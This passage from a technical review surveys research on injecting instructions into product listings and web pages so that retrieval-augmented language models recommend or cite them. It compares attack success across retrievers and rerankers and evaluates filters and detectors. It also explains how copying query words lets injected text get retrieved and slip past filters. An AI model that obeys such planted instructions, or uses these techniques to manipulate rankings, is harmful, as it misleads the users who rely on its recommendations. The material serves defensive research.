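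Under BM25, CORE-reason lost 9% of its listings, only slightly less than the 10.5% that CORE-review and TAP each lost. Saturation and the length added by the payload may partly explain why its advantage was so small. Under the dense retriever, CORE-reason lost only 1.5%.

The attacks also fail at different stages. TAP survived retrieval almost as well as CORE but reached the generator much less often. Once there, it nearly always succeeded. Under BM25, 40.5% of its products reached the generator and 39.5% were recommended. With the CORE payloads, about a quarter of the products that reached the generator under BM25 were not recommended. To stop TAP, a designer would gain most from a resistant reranker, which would help much less against an attack that the retriever already removes.

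The product's own relevance affected some attacks. TAP did much worse with irrelevant products, while the two CORE attacks did about equally well across all four relevance labels. The measure was how much the edited product changed the quality of the reranker's top five.

### Attacks that were weak before retrieval

Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier tests substantially overstated how well these attacks work, and that gradient attacks "largely collapse" before reaching the generator. Retrieval removed about a quarter of the listings with gradient payloads. But these attacks rarely succeeded even in the frozen test, which is designed so that every listing survives. They worked there for between one and five products out of 200, or 0.5% to 2.5%. The end-to-end success rates cover the same range, and RAF under BM25 rose from three products to five.

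The reranker doesn't fully explain why the three gradient attacks were weak either. In a separate test, Yin and colleagues gave all ten products directly to the generator, with the attacked one last. The gradient attacks got their product recommended between 1.0% and 2.2% of the time, compared with 77.5% for TAP, so something other than the search stages must have made them weak.

A likely cause is the wording around the product list. In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 15 promotion methods on 729 targets, all with the same ranking prompt. They optimised the gradient payloads on the ranking model's own weights, but with the prompts from the original methods. Under the shared prompt, these payloads moved at most 10% of targets to first place. TAP, which could try its payloads on the actual system, moved 24%.

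Nimase and colleagues also took payloads from the released StealthRank code and scored them with both StealthRank's own evaluation script and the shared one. On a scale where moving from last place to first counts as 1, the average gain was 0.25 with StealthRank's script and 0.05 with the shared script. The scripts differ in several respects, including prompt format and product order, and the researchers didn't isolate which mattered. Their test involved no retrieval, so differences in evaluation can produce a fivefold drop even without a retriever.

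Jin and colleagues reported a top-three rate of 86.6% for CORE, while CORE-reason averaged 53.5% end to end in the full pipeline. Most of the gap comes from using different models, products and prompts, not from retrieval. CORE-reason averaged 49.5% with a frozen context in the same pipeline, so adding retrieval made the gap slightly smaller.

*GEO-BENCH* also shows that some evaluations still omit retrieval in 2026. According to its limitations section, it tests neither BM25 nor any other first-stage retriever. However, the web-search environment that Kim and colleagues built this year does run the retrieval stage.

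### The fixed instruction and the reranker

Retrieval explains much of the fixed instruction's decline. If the listings that survived BM25 had done as well as those in the frozen test, the success rate would have been 0.505 × 41.0% = 20.7%. The observed rate was 12.0%, so retrieval accounts for about 20 of the 29 points lost. With the dense retriever, the same calculation gives 31.3% against an observed 17.5%, so retrieval accounts for only about half of the loss.

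The rest of the loss occurred at the reranker. The next table compares the share of all listings that reached the generator in the frozen test with the share of surviving listings that reached it end to end.

| Attack at rank 10 | BM25, frozen | BM25, survivors | Dense, frozen | Dense, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 65.0% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 37.5% |
| TAP | 59.5% | 45.3% | 60.5% | 52.3% |
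| CORE-review | 63.0% | 68.2% | 68.0% | 64.7% |
| CORE-reason | 60.0% | 68.7% | 65.0% | 73.6% |

This seems odd at first, because editing one listing barely changes the scores of the others. A listing that survives should therefore compete with the same nine listings as in the frozen test, with the same reranker and payload. That leaves two possible differences. The listing may be in a different slot in the list the reranker receives, or the queries for which listings survive may be harder to attack.

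Yin and colleagues tested the effect of the slot by swapping each attacked listing between slots 6 and 10 and leaving the other eight listings where they were. Among products originally at rank 10, listings with the fixed instruction reached the reranker's top three 66.2% of the time from slot 10 and 31.2% from slot 6. TAP and both CORE attacks also did better from slot 10, by 16 to 18 points. The frozen test at rank 10 always used this favourable slot.

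The generator had the opposite bias. When it received all ten products without a reranker, it recommended CORE-review's products 40.2% of the time from slot 6 and 30.2% from slot 10, and TAP's rate fell from 86.5% to 77.5%. Both stages ran on Qwen3-8B, so the reversal must come from the task and the prompt rather than the model. The reversal also means that frozen tests with and without a reranker can favour opposite ends of the same list.

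Position bias could account for the fixed instruction's extra loss if the survivors had moved to earlier slots. Whether they had depends on how the researchers chose the products, and the paper gives two accounts. According to the main text, the rank-10 product is the one in tenth place after reranking. The retriever could have placed it anywhere in its top ten. If it was third, for example, it could lose a few places to dilution, survive, and reach the reranker in a middle slot. According to the appendix on sampling, the product was tenth in the retriever's own list. A product that starts there and loses score either stays tenth or drops out, so the survivors would keep the best slot for the attack and position bias would not explain the extra loss.

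The rank-6 results favour the position explanation. For rank 6, the frozen test used slot 6, the less favourable slot, and the extra loss nearly disappeared. Under BM25, 60% of the fixed instruction's survivors reached the generator, close to the 65.5% in the frozen test. But the mix of queries could also contribute to the extra loss. If the targets came from the reranked list, the listings most likely to survive were those that the retriever had ranked high but the reranker had still put last. There may have been good reasons for that low ranking, which would make these listings harder to lift with an instruction.

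CORE's results don't fit a simple rule that later slots are better. Its payloads should often move a listing up the retriever's list, but CORE-reason's survivors reached the generator more often than in the frozen test. This may be because slot 6 is in the middle, and language models often make less use of material in the middle of a long input than at either end. A listing that reaches the first few slots might therefore do well again. Yin and colleagues swapped only slots 6 and 10, so their experiment can't show whether this explanation is right.

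### Distance from the cutoff

With a cutoff of ten, a product at rank 10 drops out if it falls even one place. The gradient payloads are short, and short additions usually change a listing's score only slightly because they make up little of its text, but between a fifth and a third of the listings at rank 10 still dropped out. Average survival across all seven attacks was 79.9% for products at rank 10, compared with 88.5% at rank 6.

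| Original rank | Retriever | Survival | Success in frozen test | Success end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | BM25 | 77.0% | 28.5% | 21.4% |
| 10 | Dense | 82.8% | 31.5% | 24.0% |
| 6 | BM25 | 85.5% | 34.3% | 32.0% |
| 6 | Dense | 91.6% | 31.4% | 34.1% |

At rank 6 with the dense retriever, the attacks did better on average end to end than in the frozen test. Averaged across both retrievers, the results were nearly the same, at 32.9% frozen and 33.1% end to end. On average, then, frozen tests overstate these attacks at rank 10 but not at rank 6.

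The attacks also changed in opposite directions, which the averages don't show. With the dense retriever at rank 6, CORE-reason rose from 55.0% in the frozen test to 75.5% end to end, and CORE-review rose from 56.0% to 67.5%. The fixed instruction fell from 42.5% to 30.0%. TAP and the gradient attacks changed by three points or less. The evidence that retrieval amplifies CORE is much stronger here than at rank 10, because CORE-reason's gain amounts to 41 of the 200 products.

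These survival rates come from a pipeline that passes ten candidates to the reranker. Survival should be higher in systems that rerank 50 or more, but how much higher is unclear because Yin and colleagues don't report how far the dropped listings fell. A longer list would also give the reranker more competing products to choose from, which might offset some of the attack's gain in first-stage retrieval, unless the reranker follows the instruction regardless of how many products it receives.

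Yin and colleagues had no control in which they added neutral text of the same length as the fixed instruction to a listing. Such a control would show how much of the instruction's loss comes from its wording and how much any unrelated addition would cause.

### BM25 compared with the dense retriever

Yin and colleagues report that the choice of retriever mostly had a negligible effect on the attacks. They compared the attacked product's average rank and exposure on the 55 queries common to both samples. Testing seven attacks at two starting ranks gave 14 comparisons for each measure. Only CORE-reason differed between retrievers on both measures at both starting ranks. Its products ranked about 2.2 places higher with the dense retriever, and their exposure was about 20 percentage points higher.

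That is weaker evidence of no difference than it may seem, because a sample of 55 queries can miss moderate effects. The paper also combines the 14 comparisons into a single test, which indicates that the attacks tend to do better overall under dense retrieval (p = 0.003). The exception for CORE-reason is not firmly established either, because its individual results come from uncorrected tests. Its p-values for average rank were 0.016 at rank 6 and 0.008 at rank 10, and a strict correction for 14 comparisons would require a value below about 0.0036.

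The gap is clearest in retrieval survival, which the tests didn't cover. The fixed instruction survived 50.5% of the time under BM25 and 68.0% under the dense retriever. Two samples of 200 would rarely differ by 17.5 points by chance, because the standard error of the difference is about five points. But the samples contain different queries and products, which may explain part of the gap.

The direction of the gap is a little surprising because Sung and colleagues found BM25 less sensitive than a vector method to a payload placed after a copy of the query. The position of the text may help explain it. Yin and colleagues appended the fixed instruction to the end of each listing, where added text tends to influence the vector least in many encoders, whereas BM25 ignores position. Unlike the texts in the earlier experiment, the fixed instruction also includes no copy of the query to make up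 for the length it adds. If this explanation is right, putting the instruction first would reduce its survival under the dense retriever but not under BM25. Nobody has run that comparison in this pipeline.

All these results come from one model family and short product texts. Real shopping systems also use ratings, sales and the seller's reputation, which a seller can't change by editing a description. Yin and colleagues note that such signals might make the attacks less effective.

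### Detecting the payloads

Ready-made filters miss the attacks that do best in the full pipeline. Yin and colleagues tried three. The best, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, had an F1 score of 95.6% on the fixed instruction but 0.5% or lower on CORE and TAP. F1 combines the share of attacks that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The CORE and TAP payloads look like advice or product copy and contain few of the commands that such a filter learns to recognise.

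The researchers then trained Prompt Guard further on examples of all seven attacks, using 104 of the queries. Its average F1 score was 96.9% on other queries with equal numbers of edited and clean listings. The score fell to 81.2% in a more realistic test with about nine clean listings for every edited one. About 29% of the alarms in that test were false.

Yin and colleagues call the attacks easy to detect and attribute the false alarms to the larger number of clean listings. But attacks in a real catalogue could be far rarer than one in ten. In the balanced test, the detector wrongly flagged a little under 3% of clean listings. At that rate, if one listing in 1,000 carried a payload, there would be about 27 false alarms for every real attack. A shop could accept this if an alarm only triggered a second check, but probably not if it removed the listing from search.

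The detector also had the advantage of being trained on the same seven methods it was tested on. Nimase and colleagues instead used a general language model as a judge, without training it on any attack, and set it to flag 6% of clean descriptions. It caught 60% of the TAP payloads written by Llama-3.1-8B and 22% of those written by Qwen2.5-14B. Neither study tested attacks designed to evade the detector.

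## Ordinary rewrites that make a page harder to find

The seven attacks in Yin and colleagues' pipeline added a payload to the seller's listing and left the original text unchanged. Many site owners who want to be cited in AI-written answers take a milder approach and ask a language model to rewrite the page, perhaps to make it clearer or to add figures, with no hidden instructions. But the retriever then scores the new text, and a rewrite can remove words that matched the query.

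Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) named generative engine optimisation (GEO) and ran the first large test of it in *GEO*. They had a language model rewrite web pages in nine ways, such as adding statistics, adding quotations, using more technical terms or simplifying the language. For each query they took the top five Google results, rewrote one of them and gave all five to GPT-3.5-turbo. They measured how much of the answer cited the rewritten page, with more credit for text near the start. On this measure, an unedited page averaged 19.3%. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, statistics to 25.2% and technical terms to 22.7%. Martinez (2026) surveys the field in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* and traces the popular claim that GEO raises visibility by "up to 40%" mainly to the result for quotations.

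This was a frozen-context test. Aggarwal and colleagues state that they didn't measure how the rewrites affect search rankings, and they thought an effect unlikely because the rewrites don't change things like a site's domain name or the links pointing to it. The omission matters more because the pages with the most to gain from a rewrite were those nearest the cutoff. Adding citations to all five sources at once raised the visibility of the fifth-ranked page by 115% and lowered that of the first by 30%.

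A later method, AutoGEO, learns its rewriting rules from the generator's behaviour. In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had a language model explain the difference between the most and least visible documents for each query. They condensed tens of thousands of explanations into a short list of rules, which a model then follows to rewrite pages. One rule that recurs across datasets is to cover the topic comprehensively. With Gemini as the generator, the rewritten page's share of the answer to research questions rose from 20.1% to 42.9%. Here too, each query came with five fixed candidate documents.

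Other researchers have found much smaller benefits even with a fixed context. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, tested rewriting methods on six kinds of content, including shop products and news, and found most largely ineffective. Moving a document higher in the model's input helped far more. *Think Before Writing* (2026) reports that simple text edits made pages less visible than the unedited versions on three generators. With GPT-4o-mini, visibility was 10.9% to 12.2% for the edited pages and 13.3% for the originals. If a page's place in the input matters more than its style, a rewrite that lowers the page's search rank could easily do more harm than good.

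### Putting the rewritten page back in the index

Kim and colleagues built SAGEO Arena to measure that effect. They took 2,700 queries, 300 from each of nine datasets, on subjects including medicine, finance and shopping. They collected up to 100 Google results per query and filtered them to a corpus of 171,003 web pages. The system splits each page's body text into overlapping passages of 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words.

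BM25 produces a separate ranking for each of five fields: the title, the description, the headings, the body passage and the structured data (machine-readable labels for things like prices and authors). The system merges the five rankings with equal weights. The top 100 passages go to a reranker, Qwen3-Reranker-4B, and the top ten of those go to GPT-5-mini, which writes an answer with citations.

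For each query, Kim and colleagues ran this pipeline on the unedited corpus and picked one page at random from those that reached the generator. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the page using one of ten methods. Eight came from Aggarwal and colleagues, a ninth combined those eight with some formatting, and the tenth was AutoGEO. The model wasn't given the query, just as a site owner may not know what people will ask. The researchers then re-indexed the page and reran the query.

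The next table shows what happened when they rewrote only the body text.

| Rewrite of the body text | In BM25's top 20 | In the reranker's top 10 | Cited in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 100% | 50% |
| More fluent prose | 57% | 91% | 50% |
| Quotations added | 57% | 90% | 47% |
| Statistics added | 57% | 90% | 48% |
| Simpler language | 52% | 84% | 49% |
| Technical terms | 50% | 80% | 47% |
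| AutoGEO | 37% | 58% | 39% |
| Average of all ten methods | 53% | 84% | 47% |

Relative to the unedited pages, presence in the top 20 fell by 9% on average, by 14% for technical terms and by 36% for AutoGEO. The average citation rate fell by 6%, and no method raised it. Shopping was the only subject in which every method lowered the citation rate. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because product pages are already well organised for customers. The losses persisted with other models. With a smaller reranker, the average loss from the top ten rose from 16% to 19%, and with Claude Sonnet as the generator, the average citation rate fell by 12%.

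The retriever in this pipeline passes 100 passages to the reranker, so the top-20 figures don't measure how many pages survive retrieval. A page that falls from 15th to 40th place leaves the top 20 but still goes to the reranker. Kim and colleagues don't give the share of pages that fell below 100th place, so it is unclear how many of the AutoGEO pages missing from the reranker's top ten had already dropped out at retrieval.

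AutoGEO may still work as claimed once a page reaches the model. GPT-5-mini cited 39 of every 58 AutoGEO pages that reached it, or about 67%, compared with 50% of unedited pages. Across all ten methods, the rate was 56%. Some of this increase could come from selection, since the pages that kept their place after a rewrite were probably better answers to begin with. Comparing the same surviving pages before and after the rewrite would show how much comes from the new text.

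### Replaced words and longer pages

Kim and colleagues give two reasons for the losses at retrieval. The first is that rewrites can introduce words people don't search for. In their examples, a rewrite turned "eating" into "alimentary routines" and "sleeping" into "somnolence". Under BM25, a few such substitutions can lower a page's rank by many places.

Rewriting pages in simpler language reduced their presence in the top 20 by 10%, more than using unusual vocabulary did (8%), even though plain words should be closer to what people type. The likely reason is that the original pages already shared words with the query, and replacing those words breaks the match whether the new ones are grander or plainer. Adding quotations or statistics, which leaves most of the existing sentences in place, reduced presence by only 1% to 2%.

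Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, compared pages before and after similar rewrites using Jaccard similarity, a measure of overlap, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score was 75 for added quotations, 69 for statistics, 30 for simpler language, 21 for technical terms and 18 for AutoGEO. Retrieval losses in SAGEO Arena follow nearly the same order, with lower overlap going with larger losses. The exception is rewriting in an authoritative tone, which had an overlap of only 25 but a retrieval loss of 1%. Perhaps changing the tone mostly replaces words that nobody searches for. The two experiments used different pages, so the comparison is only suggestive.

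The second reason is length. Kim and colleagues found that AutoGEO tends to expand a page substantially, and they argue that this dilutes its keywords. But BM25's length penalty applies to each passage here, and the passages have a fixed size, so a longer page mostly becomes more passages rather than longer ones. Expansion can still make a page harder to find by splitting nearby query words into different passages. AutoGEO also replaces much of the wording, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of rewording from that of expansion.

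The reranker instead ranked pages higher when the new text addressed the query and lower when it widened the page's scope. Some pages also lost rank because the rewrite moved the answer to a later paragraph without changing it.

### The loss under other retrievers

Kim and colleagues repeated the body-text test with a dense retriever, bge-base, and with a hybrid of bge-base and BM25.

| | BM25 | Dense | Hybrid |
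|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pages in the top 20 | 58% | 68% | 67% |
| Average loss from rewriting | 9% | 2% | 5% |
| Loss from technical terms | 14% | 4% | 11% |
| Loss from AutoGEO | 36% | 2% | 7% |

They conclude that the harm is not specific to BM25. The rewrites did also hurt pages under the dense retriever, but most of the harm was specific to BM25. The average loss under the dense retriever was only 2%, and pages with added statistics did slightly better than the originals. The clearest evidence comes from AutoGEO, which lowered a page's BM25 rank by 22 places on average but its dense rank by only 1.5, as one would expect if it kept the page's meaning and changed the words. Literal matches also help in dense retrieval, as Fayyaz and colleagues found, but they seem to have mattered little in this test.

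Technical terms did more damage than AutoGEO under the hybrid retriever, although AutoGEO did far more under BM25 alone. If the hybrid merged ranks by reciprocal rank fusion, AutoGEO's very large drops under BM25 would count for less than their size suggests, because a page that has already fallen far in one list loses little by falling further. Technical terms also did slightly more damage than AutoGEO in the dense ranking.

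### Titles, descriptions and headings

Edits to the other fields, by contrast, made pages easier to retrieve. When Kim and colleagues applied the same ten methods only to titles, descriptions, headings and structured data, presence in the top 20 rose by 22% on average, from 58% to 71%. These fields are short, and the rewrites tended to fill them with names and numbers. For example, the title "Panel Clarifies Advice" became "IOM Panel Clarifies Vitamin D Guidance", which matches many more searches about vitamin D.

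The size of this gain depends on how the system weights these fields. They supply four of the five rankings that it merges, and each has the same weight as the body text. Kim and colleagues chose equal weights as a neutral starting point and note that real search engines weight fields differently. The gain would be smaller in an engine that relied mostly on body text.

Better titles helped little in the later stages. Only 83% of these pages stayed in the reranker's top ten, and the citation rate rose slightly, from 50% to 52%. When the researchers asked the generator which words it had relied on, most of the quotes came from the body text. Rewriting both the body and the other fields put 67% of pages in the top 20, but only 48% were cited, so the body edits cancelled part of the benefit.

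Different styles of rewriting also did better at different stages. Kim and colleagues had three language models apply the combined method to the same pages and counted how often each model's version ranked highest. Llama-3.3-70B wrote short, keyword-heavy pages that averaged 296 words, while GPT-5-mini's averaged 782.

| Share of pages on which each version ranked highest | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5-mini |
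|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 42.2% | 38.0% |
| Reranking | 13.0% | 63.1% |
| Generation | 7.0% | 73.2% |

The third model, Qwen3-80B, accounts for the remaining pages. For a query about useful shortcuts in the text editor Vim, Llama's version opened with an unrelated introduction, while GPT-5-mini's listed the shortcuts. The models differ in skill, so the table is not a test of length. A good short page might have done well at every stage.

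The researchers used these results to write a "stage-aware" prompt. In it, they instructed the rewriting model to copy a page's main names, numbers and terms into the title and other short fields, and to begin the body with the main claim. They also told it to replace pronouns with the subject's name and leave clear text unchanged. Pages rewritten this way appeared in the top 20 in 75% of cases, and the generator cited 58% of them, the highest rate of any method in the study. Kim and colleagues tested the prompt in the same environment they drew its guidelines from, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. Even with this prompt, a fifth of the pages fell out of the reranker's top ten.

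### Pages that could only fall

Kim and colleagues chose every target page in SAGEO Arena from the reranker's top ten, so the share of targets in the top ten was 100% before the edit and could not rise. Even a harmless edit that moved half of all pages up one place and half down one place would lower that share. A tenth of the targets start in tenth place, and half of those would fall to eleventh, so 5% of all targets would leave the top ten. In the actual experiments, 5.8% of targets fell from tenth to eleventh.

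This is regression to the mean. A page ranks near the top for a query partly because it is relevant and partly because its exact wording happens to suit that query and that model. Almost any change to the wording risks losing that chance match. This would explain why even edits to titles and headings, which helped so much at retrieval, reduced presence in the reranker's top ten by 17%.

The same problem affects another test, in which Kim and colleagues reworded the queries. The rewritten pages appeared less often, especially when the new query was more general. But the researchers had chosen those pages because they ranked well for the original query, so unedited pages should do worse on a reworded query too.

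This objection applies less to the retrieval results. Only 58% of the targets started in BM25's top 20, so the other 42% had room to move up, and edits to the short fields moved many of them up. Some selection remains, because every target had to be among the first 100 passages to reach the reranker.

The ten methods also serve as rough controls for each other, because they all start from the same baseline. Making the prose more fluent, which is close to a neutral edit, reduced presence in the top 20 by 1% and in the reranker's top ten by 9%. AutoGEO reduced them by 36% and 42%. Selection can explain losses as small as those from the fluency edit, but it can't easily explain the difference between the two methods.

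A proper control would be a placebo rewrite, in which the same model is asked to paraphrase the page at the same length but not to improve it. Martinez recommends a placebo of comparable length for GEO experiments. Repeating the search with the unedited page would not be enough, because BM25 would return the same list. A second placebo that kept every likely search term and changed everything else would separate the effect of losing those terms from other kinds of harm. Drawing targets from all the pages collected for a query, 63 on average, would also let researchers count the pages that enter the top ten as well as those that leave.

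Tian and colleagues come closer to that last condition, and their pages became easier to find. Their system, AgentGEO, tests a page on sample queries. When the generator cites a competitor, a language model identifies the reason and makes a local repair. The repairs change about 5% of a page, compared with 25% for the rival methods. In one test, the researchers used BM25 to rank each page against 50 competitors and passed the top ten to the generator.

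| | Original page | After AgentGEO |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the generator | 51.7% | 67.4% |
| Cited, if it reached the generator | 85.2% | 89.4% |
| Cited overall | 43.6% | 59.8% |

Most of the overall gain came from retrieval. The share of pages that reached the generator grew by 30% in relative terms, while the citation rate among those pages grew by only 5%. So rewriting doesn't have to hurt a page's BM25 rank, at least when the edits are small and the editor has some idea of what people will ask.

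However, the test was easier than Kim and colleagues' because it used only fifty competitors, compared with 171,003 pages in theirs. Tian and colleagues also generated both the sample queries and the test queries from keywords in each page's title, so words that helped with one set were likely to help with the other. They didn't run AutoGEO through the BM25 test, which would have shown whether its large losses persist when the targets can rise as well as fall.

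### From rewriting to attack

These experiments show that a page can fall dozens of places under BM25 after a rewrite that contains no instructions, which makes it harder to attribute a drop in rank to malicious text. This is another reason to want a neutral-text control, which Yin and colleagues' test of the fixed instruction lacked.

AutoGEO's 36% loss is nonetheless a poor estimate of the loss an injected payload would cause, because AutoGEO replaces the text that matched the query, while an attacker who appends a payload keeps it. An attacker who writes for a particular query also has information that Kim and colleagues withheld from their rewriting model, and AgentGEO's results suggest that even sample queries help a lot.

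These rewrites can also make a page less accurate, because a model told to add statistics may invent them. In one of Aggarwal and colleagues' examples, the rewritten page gained a claim of "a staggering 70% increase" in the use of robots, and Martinez points out that the method did not strongly enforce accuracy. Kim and colleagues checked whether answers still met the user's need and found only a small drop, from 88.9% to 87.3%, but an answer can meet that need while repeating a false number. A page with invented figures and otherwise unchanged wording would keep nearly all of its BM25 match, so first-stage retrieval offers little protection against it.

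The gains from titles and headings could also help an attacker, since a passage with a payload shares its page's title. Kim and colleagues tested only cooperative rewrites, and neither they nor Tian and colleagues combined an improved title with hidden instructions in the body.

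## Copying the query into a document

AutoGEO's pages ranked lower under BM25 largely because the rewrite replaced words that matched the query. An attacker can instead paste the query, or some of its words, into the document beside the payload as a query anchor. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, compare this method to keyword stuffing, which website owners used to manipulate early search engines.

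Zou and colleagues tried the simplest version, putting the user's question in front of a text of about 30 words that supported a false answer. They added five of these combined texts per question to databases of millions of passages, from which a dense retriever returned five passages for each question. The next table compares the combined text with the question alone and the supporting text alone on two of their datasets, Natural Questions (NQ) and MS MARCO.

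| Added text | Share of the five retrieved passages (NQ / MS MARCO) | False answer given (NQ / MS MARCO) |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 100% / 100% | 3% / 2% |
| Supporting text alone | 48% / 36% | 69% / 57% |
| Question and supporting text | 96% / 89% | 97% / 91% |

Putting the question after the supporting text made little difference. When a language model reworded the user's question before the search, the share of retrieved passages fell to 83% on NQ and 70% on MS MARCO, so the exact wording helped but wasn't essential. On HotpotQA, the supporting text alone filled 99% of the places, so the anchor was hardly needed.

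But a false answer is naturally about the question, while an instruction to translate or encode the reply is unrelated to it. An anchor therefore has to improve the document's match to the query by more when the injected text is an instruction of this kind.

### Five added texts per query

Sung and colleagues used two public test collections to separate the effect of the anchor from that of the text beside it. SciFact has 5,183 documents and 300 queries, which are scientific claims. NFCorpus has 3,633 medical documents and 323 much shorter queries. For each query, they added one, three or five texts to the clean collection. They use "exposure" to mean that at least one added text ranked in the top ten. The test has no reranker or generator, so exposure refers only to the retriever's results.

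The texts came in four versions. One was the query alone, and the others added a payload from a public benchmark of injection attacks, harmless filler of the same length, or text from other documents in the collection that matched none of the query's words. The last two were neutral controls.

Under BM25, the text beside the query hardly mattered. Five texts with a payload lowered nDCG@10 on SciFact from 0.662 to 0.255, and five copies of the query alone lowered it to the same value. On NFCorpus, the payload and the text from other documents gave results within 0.0004 of each other. The BM25 formula predicts this for added words that aren't in the query.

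Latent semantic analysis (LSA), the older vector method, was more sensitive to the added words, but their malicious content does not explain this. On NFCorpus, ordinary medical text from other documents diluted the match more than the attacker's instruction did, and exposure was 13.3 points higher with the instruction. This is possibly because the medical text had a definite subject and pulled the document's vector towards it, while the instruction had little meaning in a vector space built from medical documents.

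Sung and colleagues then repeated the test with a modern dense retriever, bge-small, and five added texts.

| Collection | Clean nDCG@10 | Query only: nDCG@10 / exposure | Query and payload: nDCG@10 / exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.713 | 0.269 / 100% | 0.271 / 100% |
| NFCorpus | 0.345 | 0.137 / 100% | 0.205 / 98.8% |

They conclude that the anchor still matters most and that the payload adds no further damage. That is right, but exposure is a lenient measure, because it requires only one of the five texts to reach the top ten. On NFCorpus, adding the payload undid about a third of the damage to nDCG@10, so it must have pushed some of the five texts down the ranking. An attacker with only one text would have no others to rely on if that text fell out of the top ten, and they didn't test bge-small with fewer than five texts.

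The researchers varied the number of added texts under a hybrid of BM25 and LSA. A single text with a payload was exposed for every SciFact query and for 88.9% of NFCorpus queries. Adding five texts raised the NFCorpus figure only to 91.0%, and the extra texts mostly displaced genuine documents. With five added texts, 54.7% of SciFact queries still had a relevant document in the top ten, compared with 66.3% before the attack, so a generator would often receive genuine evidence alongside the payload.

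Under BM25, a text containing the entire query missed the top ten for 12.4% of NFCorpus queries. The formula suggests that documents that repeat the query words outscored these texts. With the usual settings and NFCorpus's average length of 232 words, a 40-word text that uses a query word once scores 1.51 times the word's rarity weight, while a document of average length that uses it three times scores 1.57 times that weight. A medical collection may well have ten documents that use both words of a two-word query that often, but few documents contain all the words of a ten-word claim even once.

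### Knowing only some of the words

An attacker can often guess the subject of a query but not its wording. To simulate this, Sung and colleagues put only two or four randomly chosen query words beside the payload, ignoring common words such as "the". They again added five texts per query and used the hybrid retriever.

| Queries | Average usable words | Two words: share of query / exposure | Four words: share of query / exposure |
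|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, eight or more usable words | 10.6 | 19.9% / 39.5% | 39.7% / 89.5% |
| SciFact, all | 8.3 | 27.8% / 50.7% | 55.3% / 94.0% |
| NFCorpus, all | 2.5 | 80.5% / 84.8% | 97.4% / 90.1% |

Two words were nearly always enough on NFCorpus, but they cover 57.6% of its short queries completely, so that row mostly measures attacks in which the attacker knows the whole query. The 162 long SciFact queries are a much better test of partial knowledge. Two words out of about ten got a text into the top ten for 39.5% of these queries, and four words did so for 89.5%.

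That result is worrying for anyone who hopes attackers can't predict queries, but it comes from a collection of about 5,000 documents. In a collection of millions, many more documents will happen to share any four words with the query, so the attacker would probably need to guess more of them. Sung and colleagues didn't vary the collection's size.

The widest test added five texts for every query at once, and the added texts made up 31% of NFCorpus. LSA's top ten then contained 7.2 added texts on average, some of them written for other queries. An attacker who covers many likely queries can therefore also benefit when a text written for one query is retrieved for another.

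### Filtering out copied words

A document that repeats the whole query looks suspicious, so a system could reject it. Sung and colleagues tested a filter that computes how much of the query each candidate covers, giving rare words more weight:

$$C(q,d)=\frac{\sum_{t\in q\cap d}\text{idf}(t)}{\sum_{t\in q}\text{idf}(t)}$$

The filter rejects any candidate whose coverage reaches a set threshold and moves down the list of 50 candidates until ten have passed.

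Good documents also contain the query's words, so a filter that rejects high coverage can remove them. In the earlier example, the words "glass", "quiet" and "blender" had rarity weights of 2, 3 and 4. A genuine listing that uses all three has a coverage of 1, and a filter with a threshold of 0.95 rejects it. A listing that never mentions glass has a coverage of 7/9, or 0.78, and passes, even though it is a worse match.

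| Hybrid retriever | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| Clean nDCG@10, no filter | 0.465 | 0.267 |
| Clean nDCG@10, threshold 0.95 | 0.440 | 0.134 |
| Exposure with four copied words, threshold 0.95 | 78.0% | 22.3% |
| Clean nDCG@10, threshold 0.40 | 0.082 | 0.065 |
| Exposure with four copied words, threshold 0.40 | 5.3% | 0.3% |

At a threshold of 0.95, the filter removed every text that copied the full query, with little loss in clean retrieval quality on SciFact. On NFCorpus it halved that quality, since a relevant document can easily contain both words of a two-word query. The filter also stopped few of the SciFact texts that contained four copied words, so an attacker could evade it by leaving a word or two out of a long query. The lower threshold caught those texts but made the search nearly useless.

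A second defence, maximal marginal relevance, reorders candidates so that the results repeat each other less. Exposure stayed at 100% on SciFact and 91.0% on NFCorpus. The method picks the most relevant candidate first and then penalises candidates similar to those already picked, so it can push down the other copies but still keeps one.

### One copy in an unrelated passage

Tamber and Lin got much lower success rates from a single copied query. They tested web search queries on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages that average 58 words. For each test, they inserted the query into a randomly chosen passage, added the edited passage to the collection, and checked whether it ranked in the top five. They also tried inserting only the query's keywords, and inserting a random sentence into a passage that already ranked first.

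The table gives the percentage of added passages that reached the top five. The query and the keywords are at the start of a random passage.

| Retriever | Query once | Query three times | Keywords three times | Sentence at start of top passage | Sentence at end of top passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 1.6 | 42.9 | 19.4 | 34.2 | 59.6 |
| BGE-large | 1.4 | 34.0 | 15.1 | 56.3 | 76.3 |
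| E5, supervised | 0.0 | 46.8 | 31.8 | 66.4 | 83.7 |
| E5, unsupervised | 18.4 | 37.5 | 13.2 | 33.2 | 53.8 |
| Arctic | 4.3 | 42.5 | 24.7 | 56.1 | 83.9 |

One copy almost never worked, except with the unsupervised E5 model, which was not trained on labelled search data. Three copies worked between a third and half of the time, more often than the averaging model would predict. Suppose a six-word query and a 58-word passage have a similarity of 0.10. If each part counted by its share of the words, one copy would raise the similarity to 0.20 and three copies to 0.38, scores that would rarely beat those of passages that answer the question. The encoders must therefore give repeated query words far more weight than their share of the words.

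Fayyaz and colleagues saw a similar effect in older dense retrievers, which scored a document higher each time it repeated the name in the query. They then compared a document that repeated the name but didn't contain the answer with one that had the answer between eight unrelated sentences. Across eight retrieval models, the document with the answer scored higher in at most 8% of pairs.

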